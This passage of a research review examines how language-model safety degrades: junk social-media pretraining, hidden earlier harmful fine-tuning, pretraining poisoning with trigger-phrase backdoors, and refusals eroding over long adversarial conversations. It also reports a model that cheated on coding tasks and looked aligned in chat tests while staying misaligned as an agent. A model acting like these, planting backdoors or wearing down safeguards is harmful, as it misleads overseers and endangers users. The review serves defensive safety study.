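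| Qwen2.5 0.5B, low-quality | 67.0 | 74.4 | 76.0 | 80.8 | 73.6 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, low-quality | 23.2 | 33.8 | 35.4 | 36.8 | 28.8 | 26.2 |

Training only on viral posts gave every model a worse score than training only on their controls. The difference was 20.8 points for Llama and 16.8 for the smallest Qwen model, but only 7.4 for Qwen3 and 1.2 for Qwen2.5 7B. On the HH-RLHF messages, the differences were smaller for three of the models and ranged from 2.8 to 10.8 points.

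Low-quality posts had less effect. They barely changed Llama's AdvBench score relative to its control, raised the scores of the two Qwen2.5 models by about 5 points, and lowered Qwen3's by 7.6.

Xing and colleagues summarise such differences with an effect size called Hedges' g:

g = c × (average after junk − average after control) / s

Here s is the typical spread of scores between models, and c is a correction for small samples, about 0.87 with four models per group. The researchers treat values above 0.3 as non-trivial. The published scores give a g of about 0.5 for viral posts on AdvBench. However, the average rise of 11.6 points has a margin of error of about 14 points, because the effect varied widely between the four models.

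More junk did not steadily make the models less safe. Qwen2.5 7B had its worst score at 80% viral posts and scored almost the same as the control at 100%. Some of this variation is probably chance. Nearly all the published scores are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 100 requests per test. The difference between two models would then have a margin of error of up to about 11 points.

The results also depend on the choice of control. The control posts originally included ones with up to 500 reactions, according to The Good Men Project's *AI Can Get ‘Brain Rot’ Like Humans Do*. With those posts, Llama scored 77.6 after control training instead of 68.0, which roughly halves the difference between junk and control. At 20% junk, it scored 91.6 instead of 68.6.

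### Personality tests

Xing and colleagues also gave the models TRAIT, a multiple-choice test based on human personality questionnaires. The table shows the models' scores on two of its eight traits after training on mixtures containing viral posts.

| Trait and model | Baseline | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy, Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |
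| Psychopathy, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Psychopathy, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 12.2 |
| Psychopathy, Qwen3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Narcissism, Llama 3 8B | 33.5 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 28.3 | 47.0 |
| Narcissism, Qwen2.5 7B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 12.8 | 12.5 | 16.9 | 13.3 |
| Narcissism, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.2 | 19.1 | 27.6 | 30.0 |
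| Narcissism, Qwen3 4B | 27.4 | 12.0 | 12.7 | 14.6 | 11.6 | 19.9 |

After training on junk posts, only Llama's psychopathy score rose sharply, and it rose half as much when Llama trained on long posts that nobody had liked. Qwen3's score fell after training on any of the mixtures, but Fortune (2025) reported that junk brought out a model's "darkest traits", including psychopathy.

Training on viral posts made all four models less agreeable than their controls, by 11 points for Llama and 2 to 3 points for the others. It also made Llama more extraverted, which Xing and colleagues count as an improvement. Training on low-quality posts made Llama more agreeable and slightly less narcissistic, but raised its psychopathy score from 25.8 to 46.1. When 80% of the training posts were low-quality, however, the psychopathy score was 9.3.

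Techdirt's *AI Models Trained On Clickbait Slop Result In AI ‘Brain Rot,’ ‘Hostility’* calls the reported traits "a vague simulacrum" of personality. A questionnaire developed for people relies on there being a fairly stable character behind the answers, and a score that rises by 37 points after training on some unpopular posts is little evidence of such a character. The study also did not test whether Llama became more manipulative or callous in conversation. In Baines and colleagues' experiment with ships' crews, a model's answers about its values did not predict its decisions.

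### Reasoning and long texts

The damage to general ability was more consistent. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Llama was prompted to reason step by step and answered 72.1% correctly after training on control posts, but 57.2% after training on viral ones. The other models' scores fell by about 4 to 7 points. On RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text, Llama scored 89.7 after control posts and 71.0 after viral ones. The smallest model's score fell by 20 points, but Qwen3's fell by less than one.

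Further training on low-quality posts lowered Llama's scores by 8 to 9 points on both tests. Replacing 20% of those posts with high-quality ones removed nearly all of the drop.

After training on viral posts, Llama gave no reasoning in about 75% of its wrong ARC answers. The figure was 30% when Llama was trained on short posts chosen without regard to popularity.

When the training steps were a tenth as large, the difference in RULER scores between models trained on viral posts and those trained on control posts shrank from about 19 points to 4. Xing and colleagues also tried a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose ARC score fell from 57.8 to 52.7 after training on viral posts. They report no control result for that size, so further training of any kind might have caused the drop.

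### Ordinary web pages and random posts

The original controls were at the opposite extreme from the viral posts, so comparing the two could exaggerate the effect of junk. Xing and colleagues therefore trained Llama on two more sets of the same size, one of web pages from C4 and one of randomly chosen posts. Lower scores are better on the two safety tests.

| Further training on | AdvBench risk | HH-RLHF risk | ARC, step by step | RULER |
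|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 61.4 | 57.2 | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| Long posts without reactions | 68.0 | 63.4 | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| C4 web pages | 75.2 | 62.8 | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| Random posts | 83.1 | 67.8 | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| Viral posts | 88.8 | 70.8 | 57.2 | 71.0 |

The model trained on C4 web pages scored 90.3 on RULER, so continual pre-training was not the main cause of the loss on that benchmark. For safety, however, continual pre-training probably accounts for about half of the increase in the AdvBench score, since web pages raised it by 13.8 points and viral posts raised it by 27.4.

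Random posts damaged safety almost as much as viral ones, and the 5.7-point difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who collect posts indiscriminately may therefore have much the same problem as those who collect only viral ones. The result also weakens the claim that virality causes the damage.

A further comparison suggests that length affects the AdvBench score more than popularity does. Llama scored 89.8 after short posts of any popularity and 61.2 after long ones. When the researchers selected posts by popularity alone, it scored 71.2 after popular posts and 64.8 after posts without reactions. Xing and colleagues' emphasis on popularity as the better indicator of damage applies instead to ARC, where popularity made a difference of 16.6 points and length made a difference of 10.

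However, length cannot explain every result. Random posts gave a worse AdvBench score than either popular posts or posts without reactions, although all three sets include posts of any length. This might be because moderately popular posts are the worst for safety, but variation between training runs is at least as likely an explanation. C4 pages differ from posts in style and subject as well as length. Training on short texts of another kind, such as dictionary entries, would help to separate these influences. The two added controls cover only Llama, the model that junk affected most.

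### Attempts at repair

Xing and colleagues tried to undo the damage in the Llama model trained entirely on viral posts. They increased the instruction tuning from 5,000 Alpaca examples to about 50,000, which had 4.8 times as many tokens as the viral posts. They also trained the model on up to 1.2 million tokens of control posts before instruction tuning, but this helped less.

The best repaired models still scored worse than the baseline. The gap shrank from 27.4 points to 17.4 on AdvBench, from 22.9 to 9 on RULER, and only from 20 to 17.3 on ARC. Xing and colleagues conclude that the effect has been "deeply internalized".

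That conclusion is too strong for safety, because neither method was designed to restore refusals. Further training on control posts made even an undamaged Llama model worse than the baseline, so it was unlikely to fully restore a damaged one. The obvious remedy is to repeat the safety training, which Xing and colleagues did not report trying. Minder and colleagues' chemistry experiment suggests that fairly few safety examples might be enough.

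The researchers also tried to repair Llama's reasoning without changing its weights, by showing it a list of faults in its answer and asking for a new answer. When Llama wrote the criticism itself, it made even more mistakes. After six rounds of criticism from GPT-4o-mini, it skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the baseline model did, but this relied on help from a stronger model.

### The comparison with human brains

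"Brain rot" is a popular term for the mental decline that people blame on too much trivial online content. Xing and colleagues apply the idea to language models, calling skipped reasoning the "primary lesion" and recommending "cognitive health checks". Texas A&M Stories' *AI models can get brain rot, too* (2026), from the university where two of the eight researchers work, also says models get brain rot "like humans do".

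The comparison relies on an effect that is uncertain even in people. In *The truth about brain rot, according to science*, Hulick (2026) reports emerging evidence that overusing digital devices can be harmful, especially to mental health, but asks whether it truly rots our brains.

Somebody who scrolls through posts does not practise writing them, whereas training adjusts a model's weights to make it produce similar text. A model trained on posts of fewer than 30 tokens may well give shorter answers without having anything like an illness. A change in style is not the whole explanation, though, because Llama's accuracy on the harder ARC questions fell from 46.2% to 41.6% even when it did not have to write out any reasoning.

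### Whether the text has to be harmful

Toxicity does not seem to be the main cause of the damage. A toxicity classifier gave the viral posts an average score of 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their controls, long posts without reactions, 0.031. The low-quality posts scored 0.054 and their high-quality controls 0.017. The low-quality posts differed more from their controls in toxicity, but they made a smaller difference to safety than the viral posts did. Llama was also much less safe after training on the high-quality posts, the least toxic of the four sets, than after training on the long posts without reactions.

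Harmful content therefore doesn't seem necessary for a loss of safety, which agrees with the earlier results on benign fine-tuning. The new finding is that plain text can weaken safety without any sample dialogues in which an assistant complies with a user. A toxicity filter would probably not have prevented most of the damage, so a developer who further trains an assistant on plain text should test its refusals again, even if the text looks harmless.

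The experiment does not rule out that harmful posts contributed to the damage, because posts with a low average toxicity can still include a few percent that are clearly hateful. Such a small share can matter, as it did among Baines and colleagues' sample decisions. Repeating the training without the most toxic viral posts would show whether they account for any of the damage.

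## Earlier harmful training behind equal refusal rates

If harmful text has made a model less safe, a developer can repeat the safety training until the attack success rate is low again. That training may have erased the effects of the harmful text or only hidden them. An ordinary refusal test can't distinguish the two, because the model refuses in both cases.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) gives a reason to suspect that safety training hides earlier behavior without removing it. It proposes that models are elastic, meaning they tend to keep the behavior learned in pre-training and return to it when later training pushes them in that direction. Tice and colleagues found no sign of this in their benign fine-tuning, so elasticity may depend on the kind of training.

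In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested the question more directly. They compared models that had received the same safety training, some of which had previously trained on harmful examples. Both groups refused equally often, but those with the harmful history usually became unsafe faster when the researchers later trained both groups on harmful examples. However, the experiment lacks an important control, and its harmful examples were quite unlike web pages.

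### Two histories

Yang and colleagues used the models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters from Qwen1.5, an open model family from 2024. Their training data had 1,000 prompts, each with a safe reply and a reply that complies with a harmful request. They trained one copy of each model only on the safe replies, and another on the harmful replies first and then on the same safe replies.

They repeated this three times for each model size and tested the resulting models on 320 requests from HarmBench. The average attack success rate was at most 0.4%, or about one request in 320, for every model size and training history.

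Equally low rates need not mean equal robustness, as benign fine-tuning revealed in Maini and colleagues' models.

### A second harmful dose

The researchers then trained both copies on up to 1,000 harmful examples and measured how quickly their attack success rates rose. They compared the two increases with this formula:

H(q) = [E(q) − E(0)] − [D(q) − D(0)]

Here q is the number of new harmful examples, E is the attack success rate of the copy with earlier exposure, and D is the rate of the copy with safety training only. A positive H means the attack success rate rose more for the copy with earlier exposure.

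After 200 new examples, the rate had risen from 0.0% to 44.8% for the exposed 4-billion-parameter copy and from 0.2% to 32.9% for the other copy. H, the difference between these increases, is therefore 44.8 − 32.7, or about 12.1 percentage points. The table gives the rates for this model and H for all three sizes.

| New harmful examples | Safety training only, 4 billion | Earlier exposure, 4 billion | H, 4 billion | H, 0.5 billion | H, 7 billion |
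|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 32.9% | 44.8% | 12.1 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| 400 | 36.1% | 45.9% | 10.0 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 600 | 37.2% | 44.4% | 7.4 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 800 | 43.6% | 43.4% | 0.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 40.7% | 41.0% | 0.5 | 2.7 | 5.7 |

In the 4-billion-parameter model, earlier exposure made safety decline faster but didn't change how far it eventually fell. The exposed copy was about as unsafe as it would get after 200 new harmful examples, and the other copy reached the same level after 800. The new examples also mattered much more than the earlier exposure. Even the copy without that exposure went from refusing nearly all requests to complying with a third of them after 200 examples.

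The evidence is weaker for the largest model. After 200 examples, its rates had a standard deviation of 7 to 8 points across the three runs, so a difference of 4 points could easily be chance. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the standard deviations at that dose were 1 to 3 points, much smaller than the 12-point difference. H was not negative at any size or dose, which suggests a real effect, but the five doses are stages of the same training runs, so they are not independent tests.

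### How equal refusal rates can hide a difference

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a mathematical explanation for such differences in speed. They study the probability P that a reply will turn out safe, given what the model has written so far. In their analysis, a small step of fine-tuning changes the model's overall safety by an amount that depends on

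P × (1 − P) × (rebound + drive).

The rebound is a tendency to move away from the model's current state, so it makes a very safe model less safe. The drive is the effect of the new training examples. In the simplest version of the theory, it is

drive = Σ p(v) × (s(v) − u(v)),

where the sum runs over all tokens v. The share of training examples that continue with token v is p(v). The other two terms are the model's own probabilities for that token, s(v) in replies that turn out safe and u(v) in replies that turn out unsafe.

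Suppose two models each give a safe reply 99% of the time and never begin a safe reply with "Sure". The first model begins 30% of its unsafe replies with "Sure". The second, which has already been trained on harmful replies, begins 90% of its unsafe replies that way. If every new harmful example begins with "Sure", the drive is −0.3 for the first model and −0.9 for the second. The same examples therefore push the second model towards unsafe replies three times as hard, although both models started with an attack success rate of 1%.

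Huang and colleagues tested the same idea in the opposite direction. They trained models to behave safely, then weakened that behaviour with other fine-tuning. When they repeated the safety training, the models learned the behaviour faster than the first time. They found similar effects with emergent misalignment and with positive or negative sentiment. Their theory assumes that the influence of one training example on the model's other replies stays fairly stable during fine-tuning, an assumption that may not hold for long training runs.

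### Reading words from intermediate layers

Yang and colleagues also looked for traces of the earlier exposure before giving the models any new harmful examples. They wanted to know which words were "accessible" inside a model while it was refusing.

A model normally turns activations into words only at its last layer, where it scores every token in its vocabulary. To read an earlier layer, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in that layer's activations would affect the last layer, averaged over 1,000 samples of ordinary text. They used this estimate to convert the earlier activations into the form the last layer uses, then applied the model's usual output step to get token scores.

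They counted harmful words in four steps:

1. Give the model one of 800 harmful prompts and let it write its answer.
2. Read the intermediate layers at four places, namely the first token of the answer and the points 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through.
3. List the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each layer and place.
4. Have another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, judge each token, and count those that name a concrete harmful goal or a means of achieving it.

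In one example, a user asks how to install a hidden camera in a neighbour's house. The previously exposed 4-billion-parameter model refuses, but "discreet" appears in 6 of this prompt's 72 lists from the layers that the researchers averaged. The judge counted the word as a harmful means. After 200 new harmful examples, the model complies and uses the word in its reply. The researchers selected this example because the word appears in both the lists and the later reply. They do not show the other copy's lists, which may also have contained it.

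On average, the exposed 4-billion-parameter model had 0.106 more harmful words per 20-word list than the copy with safety training only, or about one extra word in every nine lists. The average differences for the other two models were about 0.07. The differences were near zero in the first layer and larger in deeper layers, peaking at 0.255 near the middle of the 4-billion-parameter model.

These differences are small but fairly consistent. Yang and colleagues sorted the prompts into eight kinds of harm, such as violence, privacy abuse and financial crime. The exposed copy had more harmful words in 21 of the 24 combinations of model size and kind of harm. The exceptions were violence in the smallest model, and cyberattacks and hate in the largest.

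The size of the difference depends heavily on how the researchers read the layers. They tried other methods on one training run per model size. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the standard lens gave a difference of 0.121 in that run. A simpler method, which applies the output step to the earlier activations without converting them first, gave 0.052. A single lens, fitted to the original model and used for both copies, gave 0.302. For the smallest model, the simpler method showed no difference.

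The extra words are also hard to interpret. The judge was given only the prompt and one word, which was not enough to determine whether the word reflected a harmful answer in preparation or the reason the request was dangerous. A model has to represent something about phishing to refuse a request for a phishing email. Human annotators confirmed 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms as concrete harmful concepts, but did not check the judge's decisions about what role a word played.

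The wording of the refusals may also matter. Each model processed its own answer as it generated it, so a refusal that described the danger in detail could prime it for more harmful words than a plain "I can't help with that".

The results so far give little support for using the lens to predict which models are easiest to make unsafe. After 200 new harmful examples, the three model sizes ranked in the same order by H as by the number of extra harmful words, with the 4-billion-parameter model first. After 1,000 examples, the order was exactly reversed. Yang and colleagues describe a more thorough test with 400 additional prompts but report no result from it.

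### The missing control

The exposed copies had more training in total than the copies given only safety training, which received nothing in place of the harmful phase. Yang and colleagues adjusted the weights after every 4 examples in that phase, so it added 250 adjustments.

Some of the difference may therefore come from the extra training itself, as in Xing and colleagues' experiment with social media posts. A suitable control would be a third copy of the model, trained on 1,000 harmless questions and answers before the same safety training.

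The second round of harmful training also seems to have used the same 1,000 examples as the first, so the exposed copies may have learned faster partly because they had already seen those answers. They cannot have memorised the test, because HarmBench contains different requests. Using new harmful examples in the second round would show how far the effect extends beyond familiar ones.

The safety training was very short. With 64 examples per weight update, its 1,000 examples gave only about 16 updates, compared with 250 in the earlier harmful phase. This brought the attack success rate close to zero but may not have removed much of what the model had learned. Commercial assistants receive far more post-training.

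In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), four models became safer through additional fine-tuning with the help of probes, then lost that safety when fine-tuned on 400 harmless conversations. One model's harmfulness score rose from 0.09 to 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had gone through its developer's full safety training, scored only 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. The safety training differed in method as well as amount, so this doesn't prove that longer safety training is more durable, but it is a reason to test Yang and colleagues' result on models with full safety training.

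Superficial features of the examples might matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that when a few good examples seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately, much of this rapid recovery depended on the length of the replies. When the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, the models could again go through repeated cycles of becoming misaligned and recovering. Refusals are often much shorter than harmful answers, so Yang and colleagues' models may have learned partly to switch between short and long replies.

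The harmful training also differed from exposure to harmful web text. Each example showed an assistant complying with a harmful request, which is the behaviour that safety training tries to prevent. A racist forum post contains no assistant or request, and pre-training mixes it with far more text of other kinds. The experiment is therefore more relevant to companies that fine-tune a model on unchecked conversations or download one that somebody else has fine-tuned. For these companies, a low attack success rate does not prove that a model has had no harmful training.

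### Other signs of an incomplete repair

Other experiments have found effects that remain after corrective training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a model that became misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure computer code. The researchers had identified a pattern in its activations that they associated with a toxic persona. Further training on correct health information weakened this pattern, but it remained stronger than before the fine-tuning on insecure code. Correct code might have weakened it more, since it is closer to the harmful data.

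A trace in the activations does not necessarily affect what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a more practical failure from 2025, in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned in other ways. Safety training with chat-style prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. A broader test could detect this remaining misalignment without access to the activations.

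Good training can also have lasting effects. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to strengthen beneficial traits in a model, then fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. The model got worse at health tasks, but declined much less on broader tests of alignment than a model without the earlier reinforcement learning. Training on Tice and colleagues' examples of well-behaved AI did not consistently provide this protection, perhaps because those models were trained on text about good behaviour rather than rewarded for behaving well.

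### Text planted in pre-training data

The harmful examples in Yang and colleagues' experiment came after pre-training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effects of harmful material seen in pre-training can survive post-training. They studied poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in a training corpus to teach a model a particular behaviour.

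The researchers pre-trained models with about 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which planted text made up 0.1%. Afterwards, they gave the models supervised fine-tuning and DPO, both of which included safety examples. They tried to plant four behaviours, using separate models for each:

- producing gibberish
- repeating the contents of a private prompt
- favouring a certain product or stating a false fact
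- complying with harmful requests in general

The first three of the four behaviours survived post-training. The bias towards products and false facts could affect any user who asked about the subject. The models were supposed to show the other three behaviours only when a certain phrase appeared in the conversation.

Gibberish was the most persistent behaviour. After post-training, some models produced it for up to 100% of prompts when the phrase was present. Without the phrase, their output was as coherent as that of clean models, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. The behaviour survived even when Zhang and colleagues reduced the planted text to 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens.

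General compliance with harmful requests did not survive safety training, but the models had never reliably learned it. Even before safety training, they could not give coherent answers to harmful requests when the phrase was present. The result therefore does not show what safety training would do to a model that had learned to comply. In the first version of the paper (2024), Zhang and colleagues concluded that safety training had overwritten the behaviour, but they withdrew that explanation in the final version because the models had not reliably learned it.

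Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) revised earlier estimates of how much planted text is needed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they pre-trained models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters and found that the effect depended on the number of planted documents, not their share of the corpus. About 250 documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Developers therefore cannot assume that adding clean text will make a fixed amount of planted text harmless.

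The effects may fade with further training. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a certain phrase, then continued pre-training it on clean text. The model slowly made the switch less often, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the planted text into the earlier data.

They also planted compliance with harmful requests by fine-tuning an assistant that could already hold a conversation. This fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation that their models had been too weak to learn it from a small amount of pre-training text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a different harmful behaviour, planted in 0.1% of pre-training data, survived every stage of post-training and was more common in larger models.

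Planted text makes up a much smaller share of the training data than the 2% to 4% of web pages that Mendu and colleagues labelled Toxic, but all of it trains the same behaviour, whereas ordinary harmful pages promote many different things and appear alongside pages that contradict them. Post-training may also leave a planted behaviour intact because it never includes the situation in which the behaviour appears. Post-training does include many harmful requests, so it corrects a general willingness to comply far more.

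Neither line of research tests whether ordinary harmful web text still affects a model after it has learned to refuse harmful requests. To find out, researchers could take models pre-trained on different amounts of 4chan text, like those of Li and colleagues, and give them all the same thorough safety training. They could then train each model on the same new harmful examples and compare how quickly the models became unsafe.

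## Long conversations with a persistent user

A model might also become less safe during a single conversation, without further training, and comply with a request it had refused many messages earlier.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested models with simulated users who kept pursuing the same harmful request. Almost all of the models' first replies were safe, but most of their 51st replies were not. The experiment does not establish the cause. Other researchers have kept the final message the same and changed the conversation before it, and their results suggest that a model's own earlier replies are partly responsible.

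### A copy of the model as the user

Salmani and Lewis tested three open-weight assistants: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. They used two opening requests, whose wording they have not published. One asked for specialised medical advice that should come from a doctor, and the other for dangerous information about building weapons.

A second copy of the same model played the user, with instructions to keep pursuing the original request. This let the researchers run thousands of long conversations without writing the messages themselves, and neither side had a more capable model. Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter safety classifier, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

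The researchers number each message by its depth in the conversation. The opening request has depth 0, the assistant's replies have odd depths, and the user's later messages have even depths. A conversation that ends at depth 11 therefore contains 6 assistant replies, and one that ends at depth 101 contains 51.

The short conversations formed complete trees, ten for each model and request. The assistant wrote two different replies to the opening request, the user wrote two follow-ups to each reply, and so on until depth 11, where each tree had 2¹¹ = 2,048 final replies. A complete tree to depth 101 would need more than 10³⁰ final replies, so the long conversations followed single paths instead, 2,500 for each model and request.

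The table shows the safe-response rate, which is the share of replies at a given depth that Llama Guard labelled safe.

| Model and request | Depth 1 (1st reply) | Depth 11 (6th reply) | Depth 101 (51st reply) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
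| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The rate fell by 39 to 57 percentage points between the 1st and 6th replies, then by only 16 to 23 points over the next 45.

The figures for the first reply are the least certain. Each tree has only two first replies, so ten trees provide 20 for each model and request. A model that gives safe replies 90% of the time would still give 20 out of 20 about one time in eight. The later figures come from many more replies, but those in the same tree share much of their history, so they are not independent. Neither the small samples nor this dependence could produce drops of 40 points or more in all six rows.

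The choice of requests and judge limits the results more. The study used only two requests, so it shows that such a decline can happen but not how common it is, as Salmani and Lewis acknowledge. They also used a single classifier, Llama Guard, and no human labels. If Llama Guard reads the whole conversation, harmful text in earlier messages might lead it to label a harmless reply as unsafe, a problem that Mendu and colleagues' test also had. Salmani and Lewis say they compared judgments made with and without the earlier messages, but they give no figures.

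### More chances or a rising risk

A long conversation can be more dangerous than a short one even if the model never becomes less safe. Suppose that every reply has a 1% chance of being unsafe, regardless of what came before. The chance that a conversation with 51 replies contains at least one unsafe reply is

1 − 0.99⁵¹ ≈ 40%.

But the safe-response rate would still be 99% for the 1st, 6th and 51st replies. Even if some conversations were riskier than others, the average would stay flat as long as the risk within each one didn't change.

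Salmani and Lewis measured the rate of unsafe replies separately at each depth, so the greater number of chances in a longer conversation cannot explain their result. They also let conversations continue after an unsafe reply. Many attacks stop at the first success, so they can't show what the model would have done next.

A benchmark that labels a whole conversation unsafe if any reply is unsafe mixes the two effects. In the example, the measured failure rate would rise from 1% for conversations with 1 reply to 40% for those with 51, even though the model's behaviour doesn't change. The 40% figure matters to somebody who might receive dangerous advice, but it would mislead a developer looking for the cause.

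### What could make later replies less safe

The rate per reply could fall because the user becomes more skilful, the conversation gets longer, harmful text from the user accumulates, or the model builds on its own earlier concessions. All four change together in Salmani and Lewis's experiment.

Some evidence counts against the explanation that the user simply became more extreme. Llama Guard also labelled the simulated user's messages, and it rated more of them safe as the conversation continued. After about depth 30 to 40, roughly half or more were safe for much of the remaining conversation, while the assistant's replies kept getting less safe. If the safety of a reply depended only on the latest message, the replies should have become safer again. The trend in the user's messages also makes it less likely that the classifier flagged everything late in a conversation.

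However, a message that looks harmless to a classifier can still serve a harmful purpose. For example, whether "Can you give more detail?" is harmful depends on what the assistant has just explained. Llama Guard's labels measure how harmful a message looks, not how effectively it gets a model to comply, so the simulated user might have become more skilful while becoming less explicit.

*ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on making refusals more constructive, includes a small test of conversation length, with harmless history as the control. Before each harmful request, the researchers added one harmless question on a related subject and the model's answer. An internal signal associated with refusal was active for 93.0% of the requests on their own and 89.5% of those with the extra exchange. This suggests that a little harmless history does not matter much, but a test with one added exchange is very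 weak evidence about the effect of fifty.

Salmani and Lewis suggest that models may use information unevenly across a long text, or may tend to accommodate the user, so that one concession leads to another. They tested neither explanation.

A simple calculation shows that concessions alone could produce a curve like theirs. Suppose that a safe reply is followed by an unsafe one 20% of the time, and an unsafe reply by a safe one only 5% of the time. If a share s of the replies at one point are safe, the share at the next point is

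0.8 × s + 0.05 × (1 − s).

Starting from 100%, the calculated rate falls to 39% by the 6th reply and settles at 20%. Llama's actual rates for the medical request were 43% and 22%. In this example, the rate falls quickly and then levels off even though neither the user nor the length of the conversation has any effect of its own.

The same curve could have other causes. For instance, some conversations might be more difficult for the model than others and reach an unsafe reply sooner. Unsafe replies would then cluster in the difficult conversations, so counting how often one follows another would not show whether the first caused the second. To find that out, researchers have to change the earlier replies and check whether the later ones change.

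### Changing what the model has already written

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for ordinary tasks such as programming, mathematics and summarising. They gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, each task both as a complete instruction in one message and in pieces over several messages. All five did worse when the task came in pieces, with average scores 0.137 to 0.224 lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

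The researchers then took the finished conversations and replaced every assistant reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged". They kept the user's messages the same and had the model write a new final answer. If the model's earlier replies had been making its final answer worse, the new answer should be better.

Deleting the replies raised the average score slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577 over 2,973 conversations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.013 to 0.041 for the increase. The effect varied widely between tasks and models. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks where the model had to call software functions correctly, but fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, perhaps because the deleted replies contained useful code. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, scored 0.149 lower after the change.

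Replacing the replies also shortened the conversations, so Li, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. In the 264 conversations they used for this comparison, the score rose by 0.069 with short replacements and by 0.068 with long ones. The content of the earlier replies therefore mattered, not just their length.

In a more detailed test, the researchers replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where splitting the task had clearly lowered the score. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the final answer. This figure probably overstates the effect, because each conversation started from a poor result and had about six chances to improve by luck. When the researchers ran 60 of the replacements with the largest effects two more times, only 43 had the same kind of effect (positive, negative or none)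 in all three runs.

These experiments measured how well the models did their tasks, not whether they refused harmful requests. A wrong assumption in an early answer might affect later answers much as a concession to a harmful request would, but safety training could change this. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied safety in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*. They kept the final question fixed and found that models complied less often when the conversation history was shorter or contained refusals.

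That result fits the idea that models keep behaving as they did earlier in a conversation, whether well or badly. But shortening a conversation also removes harmful text and concessions, so it cannot separate their effects from the effect of length.

In *DailySafe*, Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) removed the assistant's replies from conversations with well-meaning users. Their benchmark has 195 everyday conversations of three or four user messages, many with photographs. In one, a user cuts raw chicken on a board and later wants to prepare tomatoes on it, but doesn't say that the board has been washed. A safe assistant has to remember the chicken and warn the user.

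The researchers tested 16 models, then combined all the user's messages and photographs into a single message, so that no earlier replies could mislead the model. The safety rate rose for seven models, by up to 6.5 percentage points, and fell for nine, by up to 10.8. The models' own replies were evidently not a general cause of failure in these short conversations. The assistant also failed by overlooking a danger rather than by giving in to pressure.

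The photographs caused part of the difficulty. Replacing them with written descriptions raised the safety rate for 14 of the 16 models, in one case by 30.6 points. Changing the number of messages had a much smaller effect.

A more direct test of the decline that Salmani and Lewis found would keep the last user message from each long conversation and vary the history before it. One version could replace the assistant's unsafe replies with refusals, another could replace the user's harmful messages with harmless ones of the same length, and a third could remove the history entirely. If the last message rarely got an unsafe reply on its own but did with the full history, the user's skill in wording it could not be the main explanation for the decline.

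### Medicine

Other benchmarks show how widely such declines occur, but each defines a decline differently. In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 2,345 Japanese conversations about medical ethics, based on 67 guidelines from the Japan Medical Association. Each conversation has three user messages, and two language models rated every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

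The median rating was about 9.5 for the first reply, 6.5 for the second and 5.5 for the third. Relative to the spread of the ratings, the drop after the first reply was medium (a standardised difference of 0.75) and the drop after the second was small (0.24).

The ratings at the start and end of a conversation are for different questions. The conversations were designed to become more harmful, so a typical one starts with a question that any assistant could answer safely and ends with one it should refuse. A model with no memory of the conversation might also get lower ratings for the last question. Asking that question on its own would show how much the earlier messages contributed.

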